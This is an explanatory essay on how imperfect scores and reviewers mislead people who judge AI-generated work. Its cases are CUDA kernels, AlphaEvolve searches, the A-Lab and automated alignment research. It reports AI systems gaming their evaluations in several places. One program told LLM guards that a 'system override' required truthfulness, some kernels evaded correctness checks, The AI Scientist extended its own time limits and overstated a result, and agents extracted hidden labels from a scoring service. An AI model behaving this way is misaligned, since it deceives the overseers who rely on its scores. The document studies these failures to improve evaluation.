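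Some of the kernels were bogus. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user who examined them noticed a fault in the evaluation. Sakana admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and promised revised results. Its follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels that pass the original benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark.

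The faulty score made extra work for other researchers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with those in Sakana's archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers had to review the fastest supposedly correct kernel in the archive, reject it if it gamed the test, and move on to the next fastest.

### Kinds of loophole

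Some loopholes come from approximations in the scoring code. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances with limited precision, so the code accepted distances that were almost equal. According to Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the corners in virtually the same place, which made the distances close enough to pass. The team changed the score to penalise very short sides, and AlphaEvolve then found no polygon that worked.

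The same risk arose with the "moving sofa" problem, which is to find the largest shape that can slide round a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments will miss the sofa passing through a wall in between. So the team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve found a sofa within 0.02% of the largest possible, and a three-dimensional one larger than two earlier candidates.

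*Incomplete tests* leave other gaps. One competition problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that works for every n, but scored it only on perfect squares such as 16, 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for every perfect square without exploiting any flaw in the scoring program, but its results for other sizes, which were not scored, were inconsistent.

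In a *forbidden shortcut*, the output is correct but the method defeats the purpose. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes AI-written code that calls an existing library instead of implementing a kernel, and code that includes a new kernel but never runs it. Testing the output can't catch either trick. The model behind *Kevin* (2025), which also writes kernels, copied the trusted version until its developers added strict rules against copying.

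The most damaging loopholes are faults in the evaluator itself, because they can give a worthless candidate an excellent score. Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that do nothing. The evaluation reads the kernel's answer from a region of memory, so if the correct answer is still there from an earlier calculation, the empty kernel passes and is also extremely fast.

An AI evaluator can have faults of this kind too. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle with three guards, one truthful, one lying and one truthful only about a particular door. A program had to question them and choose the door with the largest prize, $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee the $110 if the guards followed their rules, but the programs earned only $83 on average because the guards made mistakes. After several rewordings, a program told the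 guards that a system override required them to speak the truth. It earned $110 every time without having to solve the puzzle.

These faults are common even in tests that specialists write. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

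### Verifier's law

AlphaEvolve is Wei's main example of what he calls *verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his account, a task is easy to train on if:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
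- the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible;
- the check can rank solutions by degree, rather than only pass or fail them.

Wei's example is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. This problem has all five properties, and the score is exactly what the client wants. AlphaEvolve's record on such problems supports his prediction.

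The tile problem also appears to have all five. Mathematicians agree on what a valid tiling is, a computer can count tiles instantly and accurately, and fewer tiles is better. But the score covered only perfect squares, so the search solved a narrower problem than the one the researchers had posed. The first ST5 score also made antennas easy to rank, and it was a good score until the orbit changed. The program could still score antennas as quickly and consistently as before, but the highest-scoring designs were now useless.

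Wei could answer that these scores lacked the fourth property, because they did not track the quality the client cared about. That would defend the law, but it would make the fourth property much harder to confirm. A client can time a check and repeat it to see whether the results agree. But to know that the check tracks the intended goal, they need another way to recognise good solutions, and getting one may be most of W.

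Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8, so that partial progress raises the score. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a smooth score when they looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal thickness that all touch one another. But a score that gives credit for near misses can also reward a candidate that never becomes a full solution, as happened with the polygon with bunched corners. The guide therefore also recommends large penalties, such as −10,000, to discourage reward hacking.

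### What an imperfect score costs

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A simple model shows how much of its value the measure retains as a target.

Suppose each candidate has a true value V and the scoring program adds an error E, so the score is U = V + E. V and E are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero. An E followed by square brackets means an average, so E[V | U = u] is the average true value of candidates that score u.

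Let k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)), where var is the variance, a measure of spread. Split the true value into a part that the score predicts and a remainder, V = kU + R. The covariance of R and U, which measures how far they vary together, is

var(V) − k(var(V) + var(E)) = 0.

For normal variables like these, zero covariance means that R and U are independent. Knowing the score therefore says nothing about R, whose average is zero, and so

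E[V | U = u] = u·var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If the two variances are equal, a candidate is worth half its score on average. With both variances equal to 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. With an error-free score, the winner would be worth about 3.24 on average. This calculation is the continuous version of the earlier one with good and bad candidates, and it is the same whether the candidates are antennas or methods for aligning an AI.

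| Candidates | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000, with a rare 50-point fault | 1 | about 34 | about 1.0 |

Under these assumptions, the client always gains from searching, even though the winner's true value always falls short of its score. A more accurate score can also replace a lot of search. Halving the error's standard deviation raises the winner's true value to 2.9, which would otherwise take roughly 30,000 candidates.

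The last row adds a loophole in which one candidate in 1,000, on average, triggers a fault that awards it 50 extra points regardless of its true value. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 candidates triggers the fault, in which case one that did so wins. The winner's average score rises sharply, but its average true value falls by more than half. Real loopholes can be worse, because the winner may have no value, as with an empty kernel.

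Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. An error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. Very large errors are still rare in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, but much more common than in a normal one. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x. An error above 20 then occurs about once in 8,000 candidates, whereas a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 20 with a probability of about 3 in 10⁸⁹. A candidate that scores more than 20 therefore almost certainly has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

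Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how far this can go. Their Theorem 5 requires that

- V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- E is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it;
- large true values are much rarer than large errors, so that for some p > 1 the ratio tᵖ·P(V > t) / P(E > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

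Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as the threshold t rises, so candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random.

Theorem 6 in Kwa and colleagues' paper covers thin-tailed errors, including normal ones. If the errors are independent of V, P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected candidates grows without bound as the threshold rises. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the errors are normal for mediocre candidates and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, so raising the threshold soon stops helping. Engineering scores often resemble this case, since a simulator tends to be least accurate for strange designs.

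Both theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but a real search stops at a finite threshold. Theorem 5 also doesn't apply if very large true values are about as common as very large errors. This exception matters for kernels, where large speed-ups are sometimes genuine, so size alone isn't enough reason to dismiss one.

One defence is to cap the score so that no single error can raise it much. The ST5 engineers did something similar by giving no extra credit for gain above 0.5 dBic or for reflection below a certain level. If the simulator had greatly overstated a design's gain in one direction, the error would have barely raised the design's score. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce a new mismatch between the score and the goal. For example, an AI that trades shares would have no incentive to keep a moderate loss from becoming a huge one if its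 score treated the two alike.

### Building the winner

The ST5 team could not have tested every candidate in a chamber, so they used a cheap simulation to search through many designs, then built and measured only the best. In the cost formula, this splits A into a small cost for each of the n candidates and a large one for each of a few finalists. The chamber test doesn't share the simulator's errors, so a design that won because of a simulator error would probably fail in the chamber.

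Software allows a similar division. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes experiments in which agents improve code against one set of tasks and researchers use a hidden set to check whether the improvement is real. Sakana had published its kernels for anyone to run, and Clark was reporting the fault within four days of the paper's date. Zhong and colleagues use one AI to search repeatedly for ways to cheat on a benchmark and another to fix the flaws the first finds. Each repair adds to W, but later users of the benchmark don't have to repeat it.

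Building the antenna also revealed requirements missing from the score. The team had trouble making branched wires precisely enough, so they allowed only unbranched ones in the redesign. Chamber measurements of the first antenna had included angles that the scoring program ignored, and showed the gain falling steeply within 20° of the axis. Lohn and colleagues noted this at the time and considered it acceptable because the original orbit did not require a signal there. When the new orbit did, the engineers could add those angles to the score and run the search again.

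## Measurements and reviewers as the test in automated science

The ST5 team knew what they wanted from an antenna and could measure it in a chamber. Scientists often want something that no instrument measures directly, such as a material nobody has made before or a finding that other researchers can build on. They rely on indirect measurements and on colleagues who read their papers. AI systems now produce both samples and papers, so scientists have far more to measure and review.

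### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to make inorganic powders. In November 2023 its team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous work. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with computer-calculated energies. The team chose compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

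In the lab described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients for each target material, and a second model suggests a temperature for heating them. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target makes up half of the product or less, another program proposes a new recipe. The lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target.

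The X-ray step is the stated test. Atoms in a crystal sit in a repeating arrangement, so the crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles. A plot of intensity against angle shows a row of peaks, which chemists use to identify the crystal. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it calculated one from each predicted structure. It used machine-learning models to guess which compounds the powder contained. A program then performed a *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts the details of the guessed structures until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

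A powder passed if this procedure detected the target and measured it as more than half of the sample. Most readers of the paper understood the intended goal to be making materials new to science.

### Naples yellow

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, posted on X that the analysis had serious problems. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a fuller study. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 41 compounds, plus two that the A-Lab's team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes.

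| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data too poorly to show what was in the powder | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common fault arises because the calculations give each kind of atom its own positions in the crystal, while in real crystals similar metals often share positions at random. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should show an extra peak near 21° if its magnesium and nickel atoms are in the predicted order. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. The spacing between its atoms was what chemists would expect from a random three-to-one mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of mixture they had studied for years.

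X-rays sometimes can't distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions of a lead-tin-antimony oxide have nearly identical X-ray patterns. This oxide was one of five similar targets whose disordered versions chemists had described in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues also object to the logic of the A-Lab's test, which looked for evidence that the target was present. They argue that a chemist claiming a new material must also show that known compounds, including leftover ingredients, explain the pattern less well. Like the auditor's "no combination works", novelty is hard to check because no single measurement can confirm it, even though one old paper can refute it.

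The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. They also don't rule out that someone could make the ordered compounds by another route.

### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a human could have done a better refinement, but said in a post quoted by Chemistry World (2024) that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", without an expert improving the analysis.

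*Nature*, which had published the paper, issued a correction in 2026 after the team reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and reviewers checked the new analysis. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They upheld 36 of the other 40 reported successes and judged that X-rays alone could not settle the remaining four. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge in *Author Correction* that readers could easily misunderstand their claim of novelty. They had meant only that the materials were new to the lab's own software, whether or not other chemists already knew of them.

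The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, the A-Lab succeeded with 36 of 57 targets, but by the critics' standard it had no successes. Better X-ray data would settle some of the disputed fits, but much of the disagreement is about what the lab was supposed to find. A robot that can make most of the compounds on a list is useful, and the correction leaves that result largely intact. But making listed compounds is different from discovering materials, and the original test could not show which the lab had done.

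In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) later applied a stricter test to similar predictions. They melted together the ingredients of 34 predicted compounds and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly met both conditions, while ten others formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones.

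Three other targets formed compounds that were already in the literature, which the team learned only from a later, more thorough search. One was in the standard catalogue of known crystals, although the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". So even people who set out to check novelty carefully can get it wrong at first. The low success rate partly reflects the use of a single method, since a compound that doesn't form from a melt might form another way. It also depends on the chemistry. An earlier group working within one well-understood family made 15 of the 16 compounds it tried.

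### Self-driving laboratories since 2023

The A-Lab's group has built a more cautious evaluator, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). The software searches through combinations of known structures, fits the promising ones to the measured pattern and reports every combination that fits well. It can compare the hoped-for compound with a mixture of familiar ones, as Leeman and colleagues had asked. If several explanations remain, it leaves the choice to an expert or to a measurement with a different instrument. This raises A for the ambiguous samples but lowers the rate f at which the lab accepts bad ones.

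Another approach lets people revise the goal as results come in, much as Brooks advised using prototypes to refine software requirements. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), experts supervising an automated search of bismuth-titanium oxides could change its objective during the run.

Many automated laboratories avoid the difficulty of specifying a goal because their clients want something an instrument can measure. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a group of robots that ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals to improve their efficiency and colour purity. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that an OpenAI agent working through Ginkgo Bioworks's robots cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% against a published benchmark,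 after more than 36,000 reactions. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to the same article, but people still decide what it should test next.

### Papers written by AI

The stated test of a scientific paper is the opinion of reviewers, who read it and recommend whether to publish it. A paper has no equivalent of a nanocrystal's colour, which can be measured.

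In August 2024 Sakana AI, which also built the CUDA Engineer, introduced The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers about machine learning for about $15 each. It starts with a small working program, such as one that trains a simple image generator. A language model then proposes ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas that others have published. It edits the program to carry out an idea, runs the experiments, plots the results and writes the paper. A language model then reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

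Sakana's researchers reported many faults themselves. In one paper, an error measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, and The AI Scientist described this as a 3.3% improvement. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up the code. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the system independently in 2025 and found that five of 12 experiments had failed because of coding errors. The system had also judged well-known techniques to be novel, the same problem the A-Lab had, and had left the placeholder "Conclusions Here" in a manuscript.

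A second version needed no starting program and ran many experiments in a branching search. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by this version to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

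This was weaker evidence than it sounds. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences. The company thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper also credited a 1997 invention to a 2016 textbook. But later in 2025, a paper produced largely by Zochi, a system from Intology, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

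Some faults in AI research are very hard to detect from the finished paper. Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah (2025) designed tasks to expose bad practices in two AI research systems, such as running several experiments and reporting whichever did best on the final test, and they found several. Inspecting the code and logs revealed these faults far more reliably than reading the paper, but conference reviewers seldom have time to inspect either.

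*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that earlier research found AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. An AI reviewer with that bias would be poorly suited to catching mistakes like those of the A-Lab and The AI Scientist.

### Two committees and the same papers

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers.

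| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 64, so reviewing was much better than chance. But the second committee would have rejected half of the papers that the first accepted. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found disagreement on 23%. They estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviewing again.

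These counts can go into the earlier formula for the share of accepted work that is good. If the first committee was always right, the second accepted 22 of 44 good papers, so t is 50%, and 21 of 122 bad ones, so f is about 17% and t/f is about 2.9. If a quarter of all submissions are good, about half of the accepted papers will be good. If AI systems submit so many bad papers that only one submission in 100 is good, the share falls to about 3%.

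Some of the second committee's apparent mistakes were actually the first's. Still, the calculation shows how much conferences depend on the quality of their submissions. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer would do worse. In a trial on 500 ICLR papers, it accepted about 61% of those the conference had accepted and 31% of those the conference had rejected, a ratio of only about 2.

Cortes and Lawrence returned to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Reviewers like these can protect a conference from obviously bad work, but they will be less useful once AI systems learn to avoid the obvious faults, because they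 will then have to choose among papers without such faults, which they do badly.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Clients who ask an AI for research ideas have an even harder time judging what they get, because there are no results to review. Chenglei Si and colleagues tested how reliable such judgements are in two linked studies of research on language models.

In the first study, published in 2024, 49 experts each wrote an idea, and an AI system generated ideas on the same topics. The system produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ran a tournament to select the best. The researchers rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from the AI. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, giving them 5.64 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. They agreed with one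 another less than NeurIPS reviewers do about finished papers.

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the researchers recruited 43 experts and assigned each of them an idea at random. The experts spent more than 100 hours apiece carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the change in average score between the idea and the finished paper:

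| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 and the human ideas from 4.83 to 4.78, although the final difference between them was not statistically significant. Reviewers of the papers could see whether a method had worked, which reviewers of the ideas had to guess. The paper reviewers could also see missing comparisons and weak experimental designs that nobody had noticed in the two-page proposals.

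Goodhart's law would predict part of the fall, since the AI's ideas had won a tournament that rewarded looking promising. The experts who wrote the human ideas presumably relied on experience of what tends to work. With only 43 projects and an AI from 2024, the study can't establish how good current systems' ideas are. It does show that ideas from one source can lead by more than a point in expert ratings and then lose that lead when someone carries them out. A client who wants a good research direction therefore can't use such a rating as a substitute for the experiment.

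### Right answers marked wrong

Evaluators also reject good work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics. One problem is to calculate how fast hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

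To make the answers easy to check, the researchers supplied values for the quantities in each problem and asked for numbers, since physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways. But after the final runs, they discovered that they had not fully specified the conventions in two problems, and they had to accept more than one answer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the internet and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each on average. Its score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several other answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected their solutions, and the AI's answers matched the corrected versions in every case.

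Without that recheck, the benchmark would have understated what the AI could do. Training on the original answers would also have penalised the model for correct answers and taught it to reproduce the experts' errors. Disagreement between a strong AI and an answer key is now a good reason to recheck the key. But rechecking only disagreements won't uncover problems where the expert and the AI made the same mistake.

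Each problem had an answer key because an expert had already solved it. Someone with an unsolved problem has to judge the answer another way, perhaps by repeating the calculation with a different method. They also need a problem worth solving. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only after choosing a theory and asking a good question about it. In their experience, agents that propose new problems concentrate on details people find uninteresting and are not good at switching to an easier problem that is equally interesting. The researchers say they can't quantify this. If they are right, AI has made the calculation easy and left W, the work of deciding what to calculate, mostly with people.

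### More hypotheses than experiments

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and their results suggest that testing is becoming the constraint in many fields. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

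Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's finding that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking still gains more than five hours, so delegation is still worthwhile. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the scientists were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

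In the cost formula, n can rise quickly because AI generates extra candidates with almost no effort, but for a biologist A still includes growing the cells or treating the animals. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month won't make more discoveries just because it has 1,000 hypotheses instead of 50. It gains only if it can pick better ones. Si and colleagues' results suggest that picking them by how promising they sound is unreliable, so in that sense delegation does move the difficulty to testing.

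Even as their backlog of untested ideas grows, scientists may test better ideas than before, as long as they choose somewhat better than chance. Automation also raises the number of tests. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells, according to Scientific American. The difficulty remains greatest where experiments are slow for reasons robots can't change, such as the time a disease takes to develop.

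Scientists don't seem to examine everything the AI gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, so they probably checked more than a third.

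### Correction by replication and use

Many scientists would reply that reviewers have always been inconsistent and journals have always published mistakes. Science progresses anyway because publication is only an early test. Other researchers repeat important experiments and try to build on the results, and their attempts fail if the original was wrong. A company that makes a battery from one of the A-Lab's powders will find out how well the powder conducts ions, whether or not the paper identified it correctly.

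The A-Lab's history supports this reply. Chemists noticed the problems soon after publication, analysed the data in public, and eventually got a correction. The dispute also improved later tests, including the A-Lab's own. No client had to specify "new material" perfectly in advance, because critics supplied the missing conditions once they saw the candidates.

But correction can be slow, and somebody has to care enough to attempt it. In 2015 a large collaboration reported on its repeats of 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant effects had appeared in 97% of the original studies but appeared in only 36% of the repeats. Many of the original results had stood unchallenged for years. Correction also requires that people survive the mistake long enough to correct it, which is less certain when they are testing a powerful AI.

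Checking the compounds also took more labour than making them. The A-Lab made its compounds in 17 days. The critique took seven chemists and 29 pages, and the journal's correction came more than two years after the original paper. Chemists were willing to check a famous result in *Nature*, but they could not check every list of compounds that a laboratory working at 100 times human speed might produce.

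## AI agents set to improve an alignment score

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it depends on expert judgement, as the dispute over the A-Lab's powders did, but a program can score attempts at a few of its problems. In 2026 researchers working with Anthropic gave AI agents two such problems. In both studies the agents scored higher than experienced people had, and some agents tried to raise the score in ways the researchers did not want.

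### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than the people who train them, those people will have to teach with answers that are sometimes wrong. *Weak-to-strong supervision* imitates this with two existing models. A small model, the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and makes some mistakes. A larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may learn the task from the labels and do it better than the teacher.

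Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "method" is the student's accuracy when it trains only on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. A PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy, and a negative PGR means that the student is less accurate than its teacher.

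To compute a PGR, someone must have the correct answers to the test questions. People supervising an AI that knows more than they do would not have those answers, so researchers have to develop methods on questions that people can already answer and hope the methods also work on questions that people can't.

### Nine agents in five days

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and achieved a best PGR of 0.23.

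The team then gave the task to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings on a forum. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote scoring service as often as they liked and get back a PGR. After five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, that raises the share of answers the student gets right from 64.6% to 79.4%. The agents had a head start because they could use the researchers' code for the published methods.

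Many of the agents' methods were simple. One, which reached 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher had labelled most confidently, and then on all of them. Another, stranger method, which reached 0.75, favoured examples whose labels matched those of the examples that the student represented internally as similar.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance lowered performance in early trials. Agents did worse with a fixed workflow than without one, and much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas.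 Many of those ideas sounded principled but did not work, as Si and colleagues had found with AI-written research proposals.

### The methods on other tasks

Since the agents had spent five days raising one score on one kind of data, the researchers tried two of the methods on two other tasks. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and this student was much weaker at code.

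The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of prompting it to compare answers. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

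### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

Some agents found patterns in the data that they could use to infer the correct answers. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student rely on that answer instead. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions had come from the same language model and which groups of solutions were more often right.

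Others exploited the randomness in training, which makes two runs of the same method produce slightly different students. An agent could train many students, keep whichever happened to score best, and use that one to train the next generation.

The scoring service leaked answers. If an agent changes only one prediction, the score rises or falls depending on whether the new prediction is right. Agents used this to recover the correct labels for the five predictions they were least sure of.

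In the coding task, agents also wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked. A programmer looking for faulty solutions would do the same. Testing was a shortcut here because the researchers wanted a way for a weak teacher to train a strong student, and accuracy was only a proxy for that.

The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts, although they had worked hard to remove clues from the data. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty, so that an agent could not guess whether code was correct from its difficulty alone. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same shortcuts.

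The researchers scored every method partly on a second set of questions that differed from the training data, a standard way to expose tricks that work on only one dataset. In mathematics and coding, the tricks worked on those questions too, because both sets shared the same patterns. The researchers therefore used the chat task, which was harder to game, for the main experiment, and disqualified the entries they caught using tricks. The winning method's 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that it was more than a trick, since the agents had developed it on chat data.

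However, Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because the methods used familiar ingredients and the agents usually removed the parts that contributed nothing. In the cost formula, A was far below P for each idea. The researchers expect harder-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for results.

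The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations whose scores agents can keep raising without overfitting. The experiment supports this for a problem that already has a usable score. Anthropic calls such a problem "crisp" and says that the team deliberately chose one unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less neat.

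### Ten failures and several benchmarks for each

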